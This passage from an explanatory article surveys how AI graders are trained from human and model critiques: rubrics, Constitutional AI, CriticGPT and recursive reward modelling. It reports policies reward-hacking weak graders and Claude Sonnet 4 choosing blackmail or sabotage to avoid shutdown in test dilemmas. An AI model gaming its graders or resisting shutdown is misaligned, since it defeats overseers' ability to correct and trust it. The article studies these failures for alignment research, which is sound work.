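Both graders penalize the warm lie by about the same amount. But the one trained on the thumbs-down ranks the curt refusal first, while the one trained on the critique ranks the honest, warm message first.

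In the game, people gave evaluative feedback in 63 per cent of rounds, descriptive in 34 and imperative in 6. Teachers tended to describe what they wanted at first and switch to praise as the learner improved. Sumers and colleagues then paired new teachers with their models. The basic version earned 34.7 per cent of the highest possible score over ten rounds. Human learners earned 44.3 per cent, though they could also see their scores. The model's result rose to 42.8 per cent with two added assumptions about how people talk: merely mentioning something, as in "pink circles", counts as approval, and features the teacher doesn't mention are worth less.

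The second assumption suits a game with six shapes and colours but would work badly for values. The critic of the message to the brother didn't mention the woman's privacy, perhaps because the message respected it. A grader that treated privacy as unimportant because the critic didn't mention it might then reward messages that list the woman's debts.

A critic's choice of words can be informative too. Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022), in *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*, had pairs of people play a flight-booking game in which one player had hidden preferences over eight features, such as price and airline. A player who asks for "the JetBlue flight" when it is also the expensive one has revealed that the airline matters more to her than the price. Lin and colleagues model the probability that a speaker with preferences $\theta$ and flight options $M$ says $u$ as

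$$p(u \mid \theta, M) = \alpha\, p_{\text{action}}(u \mid \theta, M) + (1 - \alpha)\, p_{\text{reward}}(u \mid \theta)$$

The first part covers words chosen to get the right flight now, and the second covers words chosen to describe her preferences in general. The model picked the best of three new flights 52.8 per cent of the time using only the first part, 57.8 per cent using only the second, and 59.1 per cent using both. That last result is about what a model would get if it knew three of the eight preferences exactly and nothing about the rest.

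The remaining difficulty is telling the two purposes apart. "I like the cheap jetblue flight" may express a liking for JetBlue or just identify a flight. "Take out the repair bill" could be an objection to lying or just a request to cut one sentence. Both studies also relied on features the researchers chose in advance. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (2024) used a language model to translate the flight descriptions into features, which saves some work, but someone still has to choose the features, and a short list is unlikely to cover what people mean by honesty.

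### Correcting the grader as the policy changes

A language model can grade without a list of features, by reading an answer, writing an assessment and giving a score. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, start with such a grader and use an expert's critiques to keep correcting it:

1. Train the policy against the grader's scores.
2. Stop when over-optimization sets in, which shows up as a fall in the expert's own scores for a sample of the policy's answers.
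3. Collect the expert's critiques of the policy's latest answers.
4. Update the grader with these critiques.
5. Resume training the policy.

Step 3 matters because the policy drifts towards answers that the grader has not learned to judge. Ye and Benton found good evidence for this when they trained a fresh policy with each of the graders from successive rounds. The second- and third-round graders led to the best performance the researchers thought achievable, but the first-round grader, which had seen only the original policy's answers, did not. All the graders agreed with the expert about equally well at the start of training.

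Ye and Benton tried the method on two tasks. In one, Qwen3-8B wrote short stories of about 1,000 words. In the other, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 read a proposal for research on AI alignment and planned the best first experiment. The grader started as a copy of the policy. A stronger model stood in for the human expert, writing a long critique and a score out of 100 for each answer it judged. This was Claude Opus 4.1 for stories and Opus 4.5 for research plans. Using a model as the expert made the experiment affordable, but people may be less consistent critics.

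To measure success, the researchers first trained each policy directly on the expert's scores, using on the order of 100,000 of them. This raised the expert's average score by 39 points for stories and 18 for research plans. They took the result as the maximum and reported how much of that improvement each cheaper method achieved:

$$\text{performance gap recovered} = \frac{\text{score after training} - \text{score before}}{\text{maximum score} - \text{score before}}$$

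For example, recovering 35 per cent of the gap in stories means gaining about 14 points.

| Grader | Gap recovered, Qwen3-8B (stories) | Gap recovered, Haiku 4.5 (research plans) |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 8% | 39% |
| Rubrics in its prompt | up to 35%, with 50 times fewer expert judgments | about 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Fine-tuned on smaller sets of critiques | about 80%, with up to 20 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |
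| Fine-tuned on larger sets of critiques | 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100% |

### Critiques and rubrics in the grader's prompt

Changing a grader's prompt takes fewer resources than other ways of updating it. Ye and Benton showed the expert ten answers, along with its own and the grader's assessments of them, and asked it to write a rubric, which is a list of criteria with scoring instructions. They generated 10 or 20 rubrics this way and combined the three that best matched the expert's judgments. For stories, the whole run used about 3,000 expert judgments, mostly to choose between rubrics and check for over-optimization, with very few used to write the rubrics.

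Rubrics clearly helped Qwen3-8B, but nearly all of the gain came in the first round. For Haiku 4.5, they were no better than the original grading prompt, perhaps because a stronger model already has most of the information a rubric provides. Showing the grader five of the expert's complete assessments was mostly less effective, because the policy over-optimized sooner. But when Ye and Benton chose separate examples for each story topic, they again recovered about 35 per cent of the gap, using around 5,000 expert judgments.

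Writing a rubric from critiques can be made more systematic. *Feedback-to-Rubrics* (Yoshida, Kuroki and colleagues, 2026) starts with reviewers' comments on particular passages. A model drafts a rubric from them, uses it to predict the reviewers' comments on other passages, and revises the criteria behind the failed predictions. Each criterion includes the conditions for applying it, the concern to raise, the limits that separate it from similar criteria, and examples. A criterion drawn from the remark about the lie might apply whenever a message gives a reason for refusing, with the limit that keeping a reason private is not a lie. The critic never stated that limit, but she can at least read it in the rubric and object to it.

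Predicted comments were scored from 0 to 10 on how well they matched the real ones. The average over nine tasks rose from 2.90 without a rubric to 4.66 with the first draft of the rubric and 4.93 after revision. These averages overstate how well the method works, because in seven of the tasks a model had written the target comments from an existing rubric that could be recovered. The gains were much smaller on comments written by people, from 7.98 to 8.71 for student essays and from 3.00 to 3.42 for research proposals, and the gain for research proposals is within the variation between runs. Human reviewers probably don't apply fixed criteria as consistently as the model did.

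### Fine-tuning the grader

Fine-tuning was far more effective in Ye and Benton's experiments. They trained the grader to reproduce the expert's full assessment of each answer, including the critique, the deliberation about the score and the score. They then updated the grader at fixed intervals with the expert's assessments of the policy's latest answers. The smallest version for stories started with 3,000 assessments and added 1,500 at each update, and the largest started with 20,000 and added 10,000.

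The method needs a large first batch of critiques. Fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on a small number of assessments made it agree with the expert less than it had before training, and it took thousands to reverse this. Scheurer's annotators needed three minutes per critique for short summaries. At that rate, 3,000 critiques would take about 150 hours, and stories would take longer to read. A company could manage that, but a single moral philosopher might not have the time. A rubric is more realistic for someone with only a few dozen critiques.

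### What the critiques add to the scores

The expert gave both critiques and scores, so the grader might have learned only from the scores. Ye and Benton tested this with Qwen3-8B by training further graders on either the critiques alone or the scores alone.

To train a grader without the expert's scores, the researchers used the self-distillation idea from the previous methods. The grader read a story alongside the expert's critique and wrote its own assessment and score. The researchers discarded assessments that mentioned the critique and trained the grader to write the remaining ones from the story alone. This closed about 80 per cent of the gap, as much as when the grader could also see the expert's scores.

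The grader trained only to predict the expert's scores, without the critiques, did much worse. After each grader update, the policy over-optimized against it within 200 steps, even though this grader had started with 20,000 scored stories and the critique-only grader with 3,000.

This is some of the best evidence that critiques teach a grader something scores don't, but it isn't conclusive. The scores-only grader gave its number without first writing an assessment, so some of its weakness may come from skipping the reasoning. Ye and Benton also tested only one model on one task, and ran each method only once or twice.

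Two other studies are relevant here because all their graders write a critique before judging. These graders compare two answers and pick the better one, and developers usually reward them just for picking correctly. With only two options, a grader can easily be right for the wrong reason. For example, it might pick the honest one of the two drafts to the brother "because it is shorter", and rewarding that choice strengthens a preference for short messages. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that this is common. When Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the answer that people preferred, its critique was flawed 26 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In mathematics, by contrast, right answers almost never came with wrong reasoning.

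Wang and colleagues therefore gave the grader a bonus when its verdict was right and its main points also matched those in a human critique. A second model estimated the bonus for examples that had no human critique. The resulting grader was more accurate on all seven tests, by about 2 points on average, than one trained the same way on verdicts alone. The difference was larger when they used the two graders to train policies. Judges preferred answers from the policy trained with the critique-based grader in 52.3 per cent of comparisons, and answers from the other policy in 39.4 per cent. The preferred policy also gave shorter answers, so length doesn't explain the result.

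Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, keep more of the critique's content. A model turns each human critique into a checklist of points that a good critique should make. A checker then counts the points that the grader's own critique makes correctly ($m$), leaves out ($u$) or gets wrong ($e$), and the bonus depends on

$$\frac{2m}{2m + u + 2e}$$

The grader therefore penalizes a wrong point more than a missing one. Only 12,000 of the 60,000 training examples had human critiques, and a model trained on those wrote checklists for the others. The table shows average accuracy on seven tests.

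| Training of the grader | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 63.1% |
| Imitating human critiques | 61.4% | 65.2% |
| Rewards for correct verdicts | 65.9% | 67.4% |
| The same, plus a bonus for resembling human critiques | 66.3% | 67.2% |
| The same, plus a bonus based on checklists | 69.2% | 70.3% |

In the fourth row, the method of Wang and colleagues performs almost the same as rewarding verdicts alone. How developers use the critiques seems to matter as much as having them. Imitating human critiques even made the smaller grader less accurate, whereas imitation worked well for Ye and Benton once they had enough data. This may be because their critiques came from a model that explained its judgments at length, while human critics often leave out the steps that led them to a verdict.

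### Noticing when a grader has stopped working

The grader's own scores are no help in detecting over-optimization, since they keep rising. Ye and Benton look instead at whether the grader and the expert still agree on which of the policy's current answers are better. For each prompt, the policy writes several answers. An answer's advantage $A$ is its score minus the average for that prompt. The measure is the correlation between the expert's advantages and the proxy grader's, averaged over prompts:

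$$\rho = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{\mathbb{E}_y[A_{\text{expert}}\, A_{\text{proxy}} \mid x]}{\sigma[A_{\text{expert}} \mid x]\; \sigma[A_{\text{proxy}} \mid x]}\right]$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the advantages for one prompt. Comparing answers to the same prompt prevents a misleading result when, for example, both judges simply like stories about the sea.

The reasoning behind the measure is that reinforcement learning raises or lowers each answer's probability roughly in proportion to its proxy advantage. If the expert tends to prefer the answers with higher proxy advantages, a small training step should also raise the expert's average score.

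Suppose the policy writes the brother three messages, one honest and warm, one curt and one with the repair bill. The critic gives them 90, 50 and 10, and the grader gives them 70, 60 and 50. The correlation is 1, even though the grader's scores are much too close together. Later in training the policy writes only excuses, each smoother than the last. The critic gives them 30, 20 and 10 because the smoother ones are more deceptive, and the grader gives them 60, 70 and 80. The correlation is now −1, although the grader has not changed, because the policy has moved to answers that the grader misjudges.

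In the experiments, the correlation fell during training, and faster for graders that were easier to exploit. Each update of the scores-only grader restored the correlation, but it collapsed again within a few hundred steps. The correlation is only a rough guide, because it takes about a thousand expert judgments to estimate well and the expert's scores sometimes fell while it was positive. Ye and Benton suggest that this happens because answers can deteriorate abruptly, for instance by becoming incoherent or far too long, which an estimate based on small steps doesn't predict.

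Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, offer a warning sign that needs no expert. They let the policy answer with the rubric in its prompt, then calculate how much less likely it would be to write the same answers without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the policy absorbs the rubric. In four training runs, it tracked the judgments of a panel of three stronger models with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97, and its best point was always within 100 training steps of the panel's. The method works only if the grading standard is a text that fits in a prompt, which is one practical reason to distil critiques into a rubric.

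### Errors in the grader and gaps in the rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues also examined how policies exploit graders that use rubrics. Their rubrics did not come from critiques, but a rubric distilled from critiques would be open to the same exploitation. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer medical and scientific questions, with either a weak or a strong model as the grader checking each criterion. Every 25 steps, they took the criteria that the grader newly marked as satisfied and calculated the share that all three members of a panel rejected.

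| Grader | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak (GPT-4o-mini) | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong (GPT-OSS-120B) | stayed between 15% and 21% | stayed between 19% and 28% |

By the end of training, the policy was mostly learning how to get undeserved credit from the weak grader. Both graders made the same kinds of mistakes, but the weak one made them about seven times as often. Most often, they accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion. For example, a grader checking that a message "acknowledges his hard month and gives no false reason" might give credit for the sympathy alone. Graders also gave credit for claims an answer only implied, or for being on topic. Splitting compound criteria into separate ones would probably prevent some of these errors.

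A better grader can't fix an incomplete rubric. Even after training with the strong grader, judges who used the rubrics preferred the trained policy, while judges who rated the answers without rubrics preferred the original model. The trained policy's answers covered more of the required content, because most of the criteria rewarded including something, but they were less accurate, less relevant and wordier. Similarly, if critiques of messages to relatives yield a rubric that requires honesty and sympathy, a message that truthfully and sympathetically lists everything wrong with the brother's spending would get full marks. The critics never objected to such a message because the original policy never wrote one. The obvious way to discover their objections is to collect new critiques of the policy's latest answers.

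*RubricArmor* (2026) describes two other defences available to developers. One is to combine several graders, so that the policy has to fool all of them. The other is to leave out a random selection of criteria at each training step, so that the policy never trains on the same rubric twice. This makes particular criteria harder to exploit but can't add criteria that the rubric lacks. The paper's own method looks for defects in the rubric and repairs them before training begins.

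### Letting the grader choose what to imitate

A grader can also choose actions for a policy to imitate, instead of giving it a score to maximize. *Policy Improvement using Language Feedback Models* (Zhong, Misra and colleagues, 2024) uses a grader this way, much as ILF uses its selector to choose refinements. The policies follow instructions in simulated environments, such as "put a clean slice of lettuce in the fridge". GPT-4 read stretches of 20 steps and listed the ones that had helped. The researchers trained a small model, the Language Feedback Model, to make the same judgments, then fine-tuned the policy on the steps it labeled helpful.

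| Policy | Kitchen tasks completed | Science tasks completed | Street navigation tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on demonstrations | 62.6% | 45.8% | 57.5% |
| Also trained on actions suggested by GPT-4 | 56.0% | 39.0% | 58.0% |
| Also trained on its own approved actions | 64.1% | 47.1% | 59.7% |
| The same, after one round of practice in the test environments | 74.6% | 49.3% | 62.8% |

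GPT-4 wrote the same amount of text in the second and third rows, so its text was more useful for judging actions than for suggesting them. The last row shows that the small model's judgments also worked in new environments without further help from GPT-4.

Zhong and colleagues also trained a version that explains its judgments, and it agreed with GPT-4 almost as often as the version that only answers yes or no. Developers can read these explanations before training the policy. If a grader of family messages approved "Money is tight" and explained that it was an honest account of the woman's finances, the critic could correct the mistake before the policy learned from it.

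## Using models as critics where people are too few or cannot judge

A few thousand critiques can be enough to build a good grader, but people have to find what is wrong with each answer and write it down. There may be too many answers for people to criticize, or faults that people cannot see. In either case, developers can have a model write the critiques, but the requirements for the model differ.

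When there are too many answers for people to criticize, the model only has to criticize them as well as a person would. Developers can check this by having a person criticize a sample. A person who knows that the woman has plenty of savings will object to the invented repair bill, and a good model critic should too.

Now suppose the human critic knows nothing about the woman's finances. She has no reason to doubt the repair bill, so she might mark a model's critique as wrong even if it correctly called the bill a lie. Agreement with people is no longer a good test here, so researchers need to test the model on known faults, which they usually plant themselves.

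### Constitutional AI

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, worked on the problem of numbers. They wanted to train a model to avoid harmful answers without paying people to label answers as harmful. In place of the labels they wrote a constitution, a list of principles from which a model critiques or judges answers. Theirs had 16 principles, many of them similar. The first stage goes like this:

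1. A model trained only to be helpful answers a prompt designed to draw out harmful content.
2. The developers draw a principle at random, and the model critiques its own answer by that principle.
3. The model revises the answer.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat with newly drawn principles until there are four revisions.
5. The developers fine-tune a pretrained model on all the revisions, mixed with helpful answers to ordinary prompts.

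In one example, a user asked for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommended an app. The model then wrote a critique of its answer, which said that hacking would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal, and revised the answer to advise against it.

This method is close to ILF, except that a model writes the critiques and there is no selector. The model wrote about 730,000 critiques across the 182,831 prompts. People would have needed about 37,000 hours to write that many at three minutes each.

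The second stage is RLHF with a model in place of the people who judge harm. The fine-tuned model writes two answers to each harmful prompt. A feedback model is given a randomly drawn principle and estimates the probability that each answer fits it better. Under one principle, the better answer is the one a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give. The developers train the reward model on these judgments and on 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness. The feedback model can reason in words before it chooses, but the reward model learns from the resulting probabilities, not from the reasoning.

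When the feedback model reasoned step by step before judging, its probabilities were nearly always close to 0 or 100 per cent, and policies trained on them gave more extreme answers. Limiting the probabilities to between 40 and 60 per cent worked better. Long training still led to over-optimization. Some policies became too harsh, or answered most hostile prompts by telling the user they were "valid, valued, and cared for".

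Crowdworkers judged the final model less harmful than one trained by RLHF on human labels for harm, and it was still helpful. The comparison somewhat favoured the new method because the researchers told the crowdworkers to prefer answers that explained an objection over equally harmless answers that dodged the question. The people who supplied the older labels had no such instruction and had often rewarded evasion, so the RLHF model was partly marked down for meeting an earlier standard. Changing the standard requires new labels in RLHF but only a few new sentences in Constitutional AI.

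### Whether writing the critique helped

Bai and colleagues also tried asking models for a revision without a critique first. They scored the revisions for harmlessness with a reward model trained on human judgments. Small models wrote better revisions after writing a critique, but the critique made no noticeable difference for large models. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, often wrote inaccurate or overstated critiques, yet its revisions were generally less harmful than its first answers.

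This is probably because the request for a revision already named the faults to remove, such as racist, toxic or illegal content, so a critique by the same model had little to add. A human critic can contribute facts the model doesn't know, such as that the woman has savings.

The researchers kept the critique step because it may make the model's reasoning more transparent. That argument is weaker if a model can write a mistaken critique and still produce a good revision, since the critique may then have little to do with the change. The test was also limited because it compared the revisions but not policies trained on them.

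### Training on principles and reasons

Anthropic has since replaced its short list with a long document. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) describe in detail the values and behaviour the company intends for its model Claude, and write that the document plays a crucial role in training. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles* that the new constitution is meant to teach the model how to think as well as what to do. OpenAI's related method, deliberative alignment, trains a model to reason about the company's written safety rules before it answers.

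In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested whether reasons make a difference. They placed Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional dilemmas where it could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. They then trained it further on different sets of examples.

| Further training of Claude Sonnet 4 | Average rate of misconduct |
|---|---|
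| None | 22% |
| Acting well in similar dilemmas | 15% |
| Acting well in similar dilemmas, with more ethical reasoning | 3% |
| Advising users who face dilemmas | about 1% |
| The same advice without the final rewrite | 19% |

The model behaved well in all the training examples used for the second and third rows. For the third row, the researchers generated the answers with extra instructions in the prompt, such as to oppose deception and to argue openly against unjust rules. They removed the instructions before training, much as self-distillation removes the critique. The model was more likely to discuss the ethics of the situation in these answers, and training on them worked far better. This is good evidence that reasons help, though the instructions may also have changed the answers in other ways. The 3 per cent comes from the most successful of several sets of instructions.

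The advice in the fourth row is less like the test, because the user faces the dilemma and the model only advises. Training on it still worked as well as training on a set of dilemmas 28 times larger. Claude drafted each piece of advice, then reviewed the conversation alongside the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote its answer. Without this review and rewrite, training on the advice barely helped.

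The rewrite derives from the critique and revision in Constitutional AI, and here it accounts for nearly all of the benefit. But the researchers removed the review and the rewrite together, so the result doesn't show whether an explicit critique helps.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on machine-written documents about the constitution and on stories about AI systems that behave well. In one experiment, this training cut the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories were not about blackmail. In further tests, the benefits of training on constitutional documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

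These results concern cases where people are too few. People can easily recognize blackmail, but they can't write enough good examples of how to act in every situation where a model might resort to it.

### Helping people find flaws

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, studied faults that people miss. They trained OpenAI models to answer questions about a text with a short summary and to criticize such summaries. They then asked people to find as many faults as possible in summaries of long texts. The summaries came from the model, from people doing their best, and from people who had deliberately hidden a flaw. Half of the people looking for faults also saw up to eight model-written critiques.

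People with help reported about 50 per cent more faults. They found something wrong with 78 per cent of the model's summaries, while people working alone did so with 54 per cent. These figures could mislead, because some people may have accepted false criticisms. The planted flaws are a better test, because the people who hid them knew what they were. People found these flaws 45 per cent of the time with help and 27 per cent without.

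The writers of the misleading summaries also checked the critiques that others made. They judged 71 per cent valid when the critic had help and 73 per cent otherwise, so the extra critiques were about as accurate as the rest.

Even with help, people missed more than half of the planted flaws. The texts were long, and the researchers had told people to read only as much as they needed, so a careful reader could have found many of the flaws alone. The experiment supports using models to direct a person's attention, but it is weaker evidence that they can expose a flaw no reader would find.

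### Faults that a model detects but does not explain

Saunders and colleagues also tested whether a model's critiques convey everything it can detect. The model wrote two answers to a question, and the researchers chose between them in two ways:

- The model estimated the probability that each answer had a flaw, and the answer with the lower probability won.
- The model wrote a critique of each answer, people judged whether each critique was valid and how serious the fault was, and the answer with the less serious fault won.

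If the first method picks better answers, the model is detecting something that its critiques leave out. This happened with summaries and a type of logic puzzle. For summaries, the gap was about the same in large and small models, but it may be larger than it looks because people's judgments help the second method somewhat. The critiques did better for addition and reading comprehension.

The information critiques leave out may not be useful. Saunders and colleagues suggest that a model might recognize the style of an annotator who often writes poor summaries but be unable to identify what is wrong with a particular summary.

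But the information missing from the critique could also be a real fault. A model might judge that the message to the brother is very likely flawed because people often invent repair bills, but then write a critique about its abrupt ending. Training on that critique would improve the ending without removing the lie.

### CriticGPT and invented faults

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained an OpenAI model called CriticGPT to criticize computer programs. They used reinforcement learning:

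1. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT and described each one. They were asked to choose bugs that an existing critic model missed at least once in three attempts.
2. Models wrote several critiques of each altered program, and the contractors rated them.
3. The researchers trained a reward model on the ratings and then trained the critic against it.

Because the contractors knew where the bugs were, they could tell whether a critique had caught them. Critics trained only on unaltered programs did much worse, although this comparison relied on GPT-4's judgments. The same method could work for honesty. A writer who knows the woman's finances could insert a false excuse and record why it is false.

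Contractors preferred model critiques to human ones more than 80 per cent of the time on programs with inserted bugs, and 63 per cent of the time on errors that ChatGPT had made by itself. ChatGPT's own errors were easier for people, since a person had already caught each of them once. CriticGPT also caught many more inserted bugs than the human critics, who had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and typically spent about 50 minutes on a critique.

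However, CriticGPT invented bugs and made trivial complaints more often than people did. Critiques that made more claims caught more real bugs but also contained more false ones. The researchers made this balance adjustable by generating many critiques of each program and keeping the one with the highest value of

$$\text{reward model score} + k \times \text{number of passages criticized}$$

A higher $k$ favours longer critiques. People who edited CriticGPT's critiques caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT did alone and reported fewer false ones. McAleese and colleagues don't know which balance between catching bugs and avoiding false reports is best for training. False criticisms could also do damage when training on values. For example, if a critic called a genuine repair bill an invention, the policy might learn to withhold honest reasons.

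The researchers also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a person had rated flawless, most of which were not programs. When the critic reported a problem, a second person agreed 24 per cent of the time that it substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, second raters marked down only 6 per cent of answers rated flawless. The gap is partly due to selection, because the 24 per cent covers only answers in which the critic reported a problem.

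McAleese and colleagues did not train a policy with the improved feedback. They assume that catching more bugs would lead to a better policy, but warn that a critic may introduce consistent biases of its own, which could make the policy worse.

Both OpenAI studies used models much weaker than those of 2026. Wang and colleagues and Li and colleagues each trained newer graders in 2026, but gave them extra reward for making the same points as human critics. This helps when there are too many answers for people to read, but it can't show whether a critic finds faults that people miss.

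### Critics that share the author's blind spots

The main objection to model critics is that a critic may make the same mistakes as the model it criticizes. Suppose a model writes 100 dishonest messages. In 40 it invents a repair bill, and in 60 it writes "Money is tight", which it does not classify as a lie. A critic that missed one lie in five, with mistakes unrelated to the model's, would catch about 80. Three such critics working independently would together miss about one. A copy of the model would catch at most 40, and so would three copies. Training on a copy's critiques would replace the repair bills with "Money is tight", and the copy would then find no lies, although the messages would still be dishonest.

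Tayal and colleagues report that self-correction gets worse when the critic shares the blind spots of the model that wrote the answer, especially in smaller models. If a model makes an error because it lacks knowledge, it will not gain that knowledge by criticizing itself. Saunders and colleagues found that self-critique had only a limited benefit even in large models. Revisions based on critiques were better than revisions made without them only when the model chose the best of several critiques. Choosing the best of several revisions written without critiques seemed to work at least as well.

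A critic can also be biased towards its own work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Hong tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. The leading models had averaged 65 per cent in an earlier round, described in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026). In Hong's six-model test, models also preferred their own output to better human work. A developer who used such a model to choose between its own refinements and a person's demonstrations could end up training on the worse text.

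Models often do things they would recognize as wrong if asked, so not every fault comes from a blind spot. In the study by Kutasov and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 reviewed and rewrote the advice, even though the training was meant to correct its own misconduct. When given the constitution, it could write better answers than it gave by default. Likewise, a model that invents a repair bill may readily call the bill a lie when someone asks.

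### Giving the critic outside evidence

One way to deal with a shared blind spot is to give the critic information that the author lacks. In *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning*, Cook, Antognini and colleagues (2026) train a student model in conversation with a teacher that has the correct answer or the results of testing the student's program. The teacher can be a frozen copy of the student and still give useful comments, because its prompt contains information that the student's doesn't.

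The student learned to make better use of comments, as in the similar experiment by Klissarov and colleagues. The skill again carried over between subjects, here from mathematics to programming and vice versa. Fine-tuning on successful conversations was much less effective.

Evidence does not guarantee a correct critique. Tayal and colleagues note that a model with an accurate error message may still blame the wrong part of a program. Evidence may also leave a person's values unclear. The woman's bank statement could prove to a critic that money is not tight, but it wouldn't show whether she objects to white lies. For that, the critic needs to hear from her or have a principle that covers the case. If the principle is ambiguous, the critic still has to interpret it.

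### Using a separately trained critic

Another option is to use a different model to find the faults. Wadhwa, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Refine with Fine-Grained Natural Language Feedback*, did this for factual errors in summaries. A small model called MiniCheck compared each sentence with the source text. A critic then explained the errors in the flagged sentences, and a refining model corrected them. The table gives the share of summaries that improved in one of their two test sets. More than half of the summaries in that set had no errors to begin with.

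| Method of revision | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No detector or critique | 1% | 11% | 13% |
| Critic looks for errors itself | 0% | 1% | 25% |
| Separate detector, no critique | 7% | 9% | 19% |
| Separate detector, then critique | 13% | 17% | 21% |

The Llama critics were almost no help when they had to find errors themselves, but they became useful once MiniCheck had found the errors for them. GPT-4 did no better with MiniCheck than without it, probably because the two are about equally good at detecting these errors. A separate critic seems to help when it can detect errors the author would miss.

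Separate training doesn't ensure that. The Llama critics were trained on critiques written by GPT-4, so they may have picked up some of its mistakes. If GPT-4 labeled "Money is tight" as honest, a critic trained on its critiques of family messages would probably label it the same way.

### Critiques of critiques

When people can't judge an answer, they may still be able to judge a critique of it. For example, checking a claim that a particular line of a long program has a bug is easier than searching the whole program for one. If the critique is also too hard to check, a second model can criticize the critique. Developers could in principle repeat this, training each new critic with the help of the previous ones. This general approach is called recursive reward modelling.

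For the message to the brother, the first critic might object that the woman's bank records show no payment for repairs. The second might reply that she could have paid in cash, or that the bill may not be due yet. A person without time to read the records can then ask the woman one question.

Saunders and colleagues proposed training critics of critics, and McAleese and colleagues called CriticGPT only a first step, but neither team tested a second step. The approach depends on each judgment being easier than the one before. Saunders and colleagues suggest this may not hold for a plan to solve climate change, because judging the plan may require answering complex economic questions, which may in turn require predicting the effects of climate change. The approach also fails if a model can detect a problem but can't put it into words. And where people have different values, every answer may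 be rejected in someone's critique.

Researchers have also studied debate, in which several models criticize one another's answers. Tayal and colleagues report that debate can improve reasoning even among identical models, but that models with the same biases tend to reach a worthless consensus. Debate also doesn't consistently beat simpler methods that use a single model.

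## What people lose when they put their values into words

Even when a model writes the critiques, methods for teaching a model values depend on words a person wrote at some point, and those words may not fully express what the person values.

Putting a value into words can leave out part of it, a loss called compression. From "Kind, but it gets there by a lie", the model can learn that the critic objects to this lie, but not how much kindness she would give up to avoid one, or whether she would also object to an evasive silence. The words can also misstate the value, which is called distortion. Perhaps the critic was bothered that the brother would see through the repair bill, and "lie" was the most respectable objection that came to mind. More critiques from her will gradually fill in what compression left out, but they won't necessarily correct a distortion, because she may give the same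 wrong reason every time.

### How much a critique can carry

Information theory puts a limit on what a model can recover from compressed values. Let $V$ be a person's values, $C$ her critiques, $K$ everything the model knew beforehand and $M$ the model after training. If the model learns about her values only through the critiques, then

$$I(V; M \mid K) \le I(V; C \mid K)$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, the average number of bits that one thing reveals about another, and conditioning on $K$ counts only information not already in $K$. The rule is a case of the data processing inequality, which holds because processing a message cannot add information about its source. A better training method can therefore extract more information from the critiques, but only up to the amount they contain.

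Suppose a model has to learn how much a woman cares about honesty and about kindness. Each value has a weight of 1, 2, 3 or 4, and all 16 pairs of weights are equally likely, so identifying hers takes $\log_2 16 = 4$ bits. She says that honesty matters more to her than kindness. With the weight on honesty first, the six pairs that fit are (2,1), (3,1), (4,1), (3,2), (4,2) and (4,3). The model has gained $\log_2(16/6)$, or about 1.4 bits, and still lacks the other 2.6. It can't tell a woman who only just puts honesty first (4 against 3) from one who hardly cares about kindness (4 against 1), and they would want very different messages when the truth would hurt someone.

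She could have conveyed the same thing without a word. Suppose she compares an honest, curt draft with a warm, dishonest one. The honest draft gains exactly as much in honesty as it loses in kindness, and nothing else differs. If she picks it only when honesty has the greater weight, her choice leaves the same six pairs. (Her choice carries 1.4 bits, above the average limit of one, because it was the less likely outcome. The opposite choice would have carried 0.7.)

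Stating the reason for a choice adds more information when the drafts differ in other ways. Suppose the honest draft is also shorter, and there is an even chance that she just picks the shorter one. If she picks the honest draft, the probability that she puts honesty first rises only from 38 to 55 per cent, and the model gains less than 0.1 bits about the two weights. If she also says she chose it because honesty matters more to her than warmth, the model gains the full 1.4 bits.

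A person can also say how strongly she feels. If she always picks the draft she values more, we can't tell from her choices between honesty and kindness whether she weights both at 4 or both at 1, because she would choose the same way in either case. If she says that both matter enormously to her, we know the weights are the higher ones.

An experiment with real choices is fairly consistent with this. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) had 450 people make 20 choices each between actions in moral dilemmas, and 449 others choose between films. After each choice, some participants saw three statements about what the choice suggested they cared about, such as privacy. One group could affirm or remove each statement, and another could change its strength on a five-level scale. The table shows how much these corrections improved predictions of a participant's other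 choices, compared with using the choices alone.

| Way of correcting the statements | Moral dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Affirm or remove | +4.5 points | −0.7 points |
| Change the strength | +2.3 points | +2.6 points |

The −0.7 is indistinguishable from zero. The corrections helped most when the model had seen only a few choices, and their advantage shrank as more choices ruled out the wrong explanations anyway. But a model had proposed the reasons and people only edited them, so the experiment doesn't show how much people would add in their own words.

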